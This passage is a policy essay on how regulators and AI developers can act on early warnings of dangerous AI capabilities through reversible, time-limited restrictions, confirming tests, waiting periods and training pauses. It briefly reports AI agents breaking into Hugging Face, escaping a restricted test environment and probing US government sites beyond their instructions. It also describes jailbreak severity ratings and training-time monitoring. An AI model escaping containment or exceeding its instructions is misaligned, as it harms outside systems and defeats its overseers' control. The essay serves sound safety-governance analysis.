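Companies' own safety policies, such as the one that led Anthropic to strengthen its biology safeguards in 2025, often apply before any government power does. Under SB 53, California can now seek penalties from a large developer that fails to follow its own published safety policy.

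Anthropic's policy includes a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, because faster research could leave less time to find and fix dangers in each new model. The company meets the threshold if it observes such a speed-up or expects one. On November 10, 2026, in a filing for its planned share sale, Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

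Five days earlier, METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR had access to internal data and estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the increase. It also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

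This fairly strongly supports the claim that progress has sped up, because METR is independent and saw the company's data. The cause is less certain, since more computing power or better ideas from human researchers could also make models improve faster. Well-specified tasks also may not be typical of research, where deciding what to work on can be the hard part.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers speed up. That may be a good reason for secrecy, but anyone relying on the estimate has to trust METR's judgment.

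Precautions based on a forecast can start sooner than those based on a measurement, which is useful if the danger grows quickly. But while a second team can repeat a test on a current model, it can only dispute a forecast, which nobody can confirm until the future models exist. The company also makes the forecast itself, so a less cautious developer with the same data could say that it expects no such speed-up. A policy that relies on forecasts should therefore include a date by which the company will compare its forecast with what happened.

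### Where the gaps are

| Power | Evidence needed | What it can require | How fast | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU qualified alert | Reason to suspect a concrete risk | Nothing by itself, but it can lead to questions, testing or a recall | Decision within two weeks of a complete alert | AI Office closes it, or the panel withdraws it |
| EU recall | "Necessary and appropriate" | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | No deadline | Commission decision or binding commitments |
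| EU interim measures | Urgent risk and an apparent breach of the Act | Keeping a model off the market | Before formal proceedings | No expiry date in the regulation |
| US export letter | "Unacceptable risk" of reaching foreign military intelligence | A licence for foreign access | Immediately | Commerce Department withdraws it |
| White House Accord | None | Safety teams and auditors, voluntarily | By December 31, 2026 | No legal duty to end |
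| California's SB 53 | A serious incident | A report | 15 days, or 24 hours in an emergency | Standing duty |
| New York's RAISE Act | A serious incident | A report | 72 hours, from January 2027 | Standing duty |
| UK AI Security Institute | Its own judgment | Nothing, but it can publish results | Whenever results are ready | It can publish new results |
| Anthropic's AI-research threshold | An observed or expected speed-up | What the company's own policy prescribes | When the company decides | Company reassessment |

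None of the three powers that can take a model away from users requires anyone to independently repeat the finding by a deadline. The Commission can retest a model at any time, and the Commerce Department can ask its own testers to do so, but neither has to. A restriction based on a mistaken result could therefore last until officials chose to re-examine it.

The state laws, by contrast, set firm deadlines, but these start only after an incident. If an outside team finds a dangerous capability before anyone has misused it, neither state's incident rules require the developer to report it. The EU panel is the only body in the table with a formal procedure for passing on such a finding, but the researchers would first have to persuade the panel to take it up.

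Government bodies also seldom have both good testing and legal power. Britain has an experienced testing institute that can't give orders, while the EU has broad powers but a small staff. The US Commerce Department has both a testing centre and the power to restrict a model, but export law does not require it to consult the centre before restricting one.

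## Which measures can be taken early and undone later?

Officials can undo most responses to an early warning about an AI model, such as private warnings, extra monitoring and a short delay before release, without much lasting harm. Suspending a model that people already rely on does more harm, some of which remains after the model comes back. An early restriction is much safer if officials decide on the first day which test would confirm or rule out the danger, who will run it and when the restriction will end.

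### Eight possible responses

| Response | Cost if the finding is wrong | How to undo it | When one early finding is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private warning to the developer and likely victims | A few hours' work and some needless worry | Send a correction | Almost always |
| Demand for the developer's data | Staff time and a risk of leaks | Drop the demand | When there is reason to suspect a danger |
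| Urgent retest | Testers' time and computing | Stop the test | When the finding would matter if true |
| Extra monitoring | More computing and less privacy for users | Switch it off and delete the records | When misuse is plausible and monitors could spot it |
| Limited access | Lost work for those left out, and disputes over who qualifies | Admit more users | When the model may add to what attackers can already do |
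| Delayed release | Lost revenue, and defenders wait for a useful tool | Release the model | When a useful test can finish during the delay |
| Suspension of a model in use | Interrupted services and lost trust | Restore it, though some customers will have left | Only for a severe danger, and for a few days at first |
| Ban on publishing weights | Researchers and small companies can't adapt the model | Allow publication later | When the danger is severe and a test can finish soon |

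The first three measures restrict nobody, so a regulator can start them all within hours of a plausible report. The order of the rest is rough. A permanent ban on publishing weights is a heavy restriction, but a one-month hold disrupts no existing users and lets the developer publish afterwards, so it may need less evidence than a suspension.

Monitoring can trigger a pause as well as collect data. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company expanded its monitoring of models in training. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), automated detectors pass worrying activity to more powerful automated investigators, which page staff about the most serious cases. If the staff can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule is very strict, but it is tolerable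 because a false alarm interrupts only one piece of work. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing as running the monitored models.

### What makes a restriction correctable?

Officials should begin with a written finding that states what testers found, what harm could follow and what is still unknown. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* recommends that the US government write such a finding before suspending a public model and send it to congressional committees within 48 hours. Congress would then have seen the evidence behind the Fable 5 order almost at once. But the proposal also requires the finding to show "broad, ongoing harm", which officials could never do before the first attack. For a restriction of a few weeks, showing a plausible route to severe harm and some evidence that the model adds to what attackers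 can already do should be enough.

The same document should name a confirming test, the team that will run it and the deadline. It should also give the criteria for lifting the restriction, because officials who choose them after seeing the results can always find a reason to keep it in place. The criteria are usually met either when the test shows that the alarm was wrong or when the developer fixes the problem and outsiders can't get past the fix.

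The restriction should expire soon after the test is due unless officials renew it with new evidence. If the developer delays the test, the restriction should last that many days longer, so that the developer can't escape it by stalling. If the regulator is late, the restriction should lapse, with perhaps one short extension when a test is already running and the possible harm is extreme.

An expiry date also limits the harm a mistaken restriction can do, so weaker evidence is enough to justify acting. Suppose a mistaken restriction does 1 unit of harm a week, confirmation takes two weeks, and leaving a dangerous model unrestricted for those two weeks would do 10 units. If the restriction expires after two weeks, a mistake does 2 units of harm, and acting is worthwhile when the danger is more than 17% likely to be real. If officials tend to forget restrictions and leave them in place for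 ten weeks, a mistake does 10 units of harm, and the required likelihood rises to 50%.

The developer also needs a quick way to appeal to someone who did not impose the restriction. The restriction should normally stay in force during the appeal, because suspending it would leave the public exposed in the weeks when officials know least.

A government could decide some of this before any warning arrives. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes "if-then" triggers, under which a particular capability or pattern of incidents would automatically lead to tighter access, an independent review or a suspension. Officials would review the arrangements every three or six months, but even a quarterly review is too slow for a restriction based on a single result. Xavier has not tested the framework.

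### Do temporary measures really end?

Critics of early action worry that temporary restrictions will become permanent. Some have and others haven't, and expiry dates seem to work best when someone is also responsible for producing evidence on whether the restriction is still needed.

In a 2010 survey of American health, safety and environmental regulation, Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen used the term "planned adaptation" for programmes that revise their rules when knowledge improves and also take steps to improve it. They found few such programmes.

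A government can set a rule on disputed evidence but postpone the expensive part until other people have checked that evidence. The United States did this with its limits on fine particles in the air. The Environmental Protection Agency set the limits in 1997, relying heavily on two studies that linked the particles to early deaths. Industry groups disputed the studies and demanded the raw data. President Bill Clinton directed the agency to finish another scientific review before anyone had to install new controls, and Congress paid for more research. A separate team reanalysed the original data and upheld the main findings in 2000. In 2006 the agency kept the annual limit and tightened the daily one.

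Drug regulators have much more experience of provisional decisions. Under accelerated approval, the US Food and Drug Administration can approve a drug because it improves an early sign, such as the size of a tumour, and the company must then run a trial to confirm that patients benefit. Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff examined 46 such approvals of cancer drugs in a 2024 paper in *JAMA*. More than five years after approval, 29 had become ordinary approvals, ten had been withdrawn by the agency or the company, and seven were unresolved. Only 20 of the 46 had shown a clinical benefit in a confirmatory trial, so at least nine became ordinary approvals without one.

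Withdrawal can also take years after a confirmatory trial fails. Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, received accelerated approval in 2011. Its confirmatory trial showed no benefit in 2019, but the FDA did not withdraw the approval until 2023. The approval had no expiry date, so the FDA had to argue for removing the drug while the company was still selling it. The European Union's conditional approvals expire after a year unless renewed. This is a better model for AI restrictions because they would end by default.

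But legislators can renew a law without learning anything new about the threat. When the US Congress passed the Patriot Act after the September 11 attacks, it set 16 surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent, and it renewed the other two several times before letting them lapse in 2020. By contrast, most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act expired on schedule after two years. It is probably easier to tell when an epidemic has ended than when a terrorist threat has, and AI hacking may be more like terrorism in this respect. Officials should therefore have to produce a new test result to renew an AI restriction, because otherwise they could always repeat that the danger remains.

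### Sixty days after an invented warning

Suppose a university team reports that a model already on sale, with its safeguards on, took control of a simulated hospital network in 3 of 10 runs. On day 1, the regulator privately warns the developer and hospital security teams. It also asks the developer to share its own test results and any signs that customers have tried something similar.

On day 2 the regulator asks a national testing institute to repeat the experiment on a different network and to run older models for comparison, with results due by day 14. It explains in writing that nobody yet knows whether the new model is more dangerous than the old ones. On day 3 the regulator tells the developer to limit long, automated network tasks to customers who have verified their identity. Everyone else can still use the model for other work. The limit expires on day 17.

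The developer appeals on day 6, arguing that older models can do the same. The reviewer leaves the limit in place but tells the institute to test the older models first, because finding the same capability in them would resolve the case fastest.

On day 14 the institute reports that the new model succeeded in 7 of 20 runs and the best older model in 1 of 20. If the two were equally capable, the new model would do this much better by chance only about 2% of the time. The regulator renews the limit until day 45 and promises to lift it as soon as outside testers have tried 40 times to get past a fix and failed every time. If the new model had also succeeded in only 1 of 20 runs, the limit would have lapsed on day 17, and some customers would have lost one feature for two weeks.

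The developer delivers a fix on day 30, but the testers get past it four times by rewording their requests. They fail in all 40 attempts against a second version, and the regulator lifts the limit on day 43. If the attempts were independent, the testers' true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, and a determined attacker would try more than 40 times, so the developer keeps the extra monitoring. On day 60 the regulator publishes its reasons and the results, leaving out details that would help attackers.

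The same timetable would not work for a biology warning that needs a laboratory trial. The regulator would need a lighter measure, such as a filter, that the developer could tolerate for a year.

### How to get a second result sooner

Tests are often delayed mainly because nobody is ready to run them. GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends running laboratory trials of this kind every six months, because a careful study rarely fits between two commercial releases. The main obstacle is finding good staff, particularly trial organisers, and money matters less. A standing team could keep a laboratory, an approved protocol and a list of volunteers ready so that each trial wouldn't have to be set up from scratch, much as British hospitals could add a new drug to the existing RECOVERY trial.

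GovAI also recommends piloting studies of how much AI helps experts, and developing safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need for them. Otherwise companies could spend months building safeguards after a danger is confirmed. Companies should also think in advance about which result would lead them to switch the safeguards on.

Testers already embedded in the company can also save time, because they could start checking a report the day it arrived without first negotiating for access. Amodei has called for embedded evaluators with access similar to an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. They may become too friendly with their hosts, or the company may end the arrangement after an unwelcome finding, so for a serious warning they should help a second team rather than replace it.

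Jailbreak reports cause a different delay, because people can agree about what happened and still disagree about how much it matters. After Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic published a draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks that help with hacking, from 0 to 4. Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The rating combines four criteria:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
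- Breadth is how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

A jailbreak that adds no capability is rated 0, whatever its other scores. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. A jailbreak that helped someone find the flaw in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would be rated 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

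Applying the scale to Amazon's report on Fable 5 would probably have narrowed the argument to whether other available models could do the same things. If Anthropic's tests were right, they could, and the rating would have been 0. The same method might still have had worse uses, but officials could have specified a second test for those.

Under the draft's rule for early evidence, assessors can raise the initial rating but never lower it. This prevents a company from persuading them to downgrade a serious finding, but early findings often turn out to be less important than they looked. Officials should be able to lower a rating if an independent test contradicts the evidence behind it. They should also have someone other than the developer do the scoring.

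### Waiting periods and training delays

A waiting period starts automatically, so it doesn't depend on evidence of danger. Amodei proposed one in November 2026 for models significantly more capable than their predecessors. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using such a model to help develop later ones, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) says it could grow over time.

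A wait of fourteen days is long enough to repeat a hacking test whose runs take less than a day. Sixty days would barely cover the eight weeks of laboratory sessions in Active Site's biology trial, even if the volunteers were ready on the first day. So a wait helps confirm a finding only if testers get the model at the start.

A waiting period on improved models seems to have a modest effect on the pace of AI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled a 60- to 90-day wait on every improved model from January 2027. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports median delays of about two months to the point when AI could fully automate AI research, and three and a half to five months to the point when it could automate nearly all office work. A 14-day wait would delay those milestones by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively.

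In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are limited because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. The two analyses agree fairly well, but both use the same group's model and could share its mistakes.

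Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He imagines that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach extreme capabilities, in which case the waits would total only 12 weeks. This is a strong objection to treating the wait as a solution to the risks of self-improving AI, but a weaker one to using the time for tests, since two weeks can be enough to learn whether a model can do something new.

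Anthropic also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and was not responding to an incident. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

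The AI Futures Project estimated that this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because Anthropic's other research would continue. Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. A six-week delay can equal a large part of a company's lead and still have almost no effect on when dangerous AI arrives. But Anthropic's stated aim was better security, which the estimate doesn't measure. The delay would have been worthwhile if the new model's weights were much harder to steal in January than in November, and an outside security team could check whether they were.

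Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. This protects the public more directly than delaying training, although Anthropic's own staff can still use the models.

### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows why criteria for restarting matter. Immediately after the Hugging Face intrusion, the company stopped using its leading models for research work that could run code or reach the internet. It then restarted that work as each part met new security rules.

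OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It kept its largest planned run on hold while it tried smaller ones. It acted partly on what it called "preliminary evidence" that its model Astra might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking, and later tests supported the warning.

Less than six weeks after publishing that account, OpenAI paused training again. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's agents had escaped from a restricted test environment and that the improvements it made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough. OpenAI had also just disclosed that agents searching US government websites had gone beyond their instructions.

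OpenAI promised to resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, 2026). That is hardly a criterion, because only OpenAI could say whether it was confident. It resumed about four weeks later, after barring the training systems from the internet (Reuters, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes using its strongest models to attack the new barriers. These attacks are a much better basis for restarting than confidence, though an outside team should ideally have repeated them.

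The pauses were easy to reverse, and the second one suggests that OpenAI restarted too early after the first. OpenAI expects to pause again. Repeated pauses aren't necessarily a failure, as long as each restart requires passing a harder test than the last.

### Would rivals gain?

In September, President Trump rejected a general slowdown, saying the United States was leading China "by a lot" and would stay ahead. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei answers that America has other ways to hold China back and a large enough lead to take reasonable precautions.

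The objection is stronger for longer delays. Amodei thinks American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A two-week hold would use up 4% to 8% of that lead, a small loss for the chance to check a serious warning. The 126-day delay that Gould and Bostock estimate for a 60-day wait would use up between a third and two-thirds of it if Chinese companies did nothing similar. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead, and therefore calls for an international agreement.

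Domestic competitors are an easier problem. If a warning concerns an ability that several models share, restricting one of them mostly moves customers to another, so the regulator should test them all and restrict every model that fails. If only one model has the dangerous ability, its competitors will gain some business during the hold, but the hold also protects people most in that case.

### Would companies stop looking for dangers?

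Penalising people for reporting early warnings, as the Fable 5 order and the Omicron travel bans did, can stop them from reporting. The Atlantic Council warns that companies may stop sharing results with government testers if those results can lead to restrictions.

Suppose a company can run an optional test that costs 1 unit and has a 10% chance of an alarming result. Running the test is worth an average of 3 units to the company because it may reveal a problem early. If an alarming result leads to a suspension that costs 50 units, the test has an expected cost of 6 units, and the company will skip it. If the result leads to a narrow two-week limit that costs 5 units, the expected cost is 1.5 units, and the company will run the test. Light first responses therefore reduce the damage from false alarms and encourage companies to keep running tests that can give early warnings.

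The Atlantic Council proposes that the thresholds for review should not depend on what companies volunteer. If every sufficiently capable model has to undergo the same outside tests, a company can't escape scrutiny by testing less. But a fixed set of tests will miss dangers that nobody has thought of, and companies' own staff are often best placed to find those.

Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes to a system that NASA runs, and those who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents. To encourage voluntary reports, an AI regulator could likewise promise not to fine a company for a problem that it reports promptly, while imposing heavy fines for hiding one. The regulator should not promise to leave the model unrestricted, because reporting a danger does not make it less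 serious.
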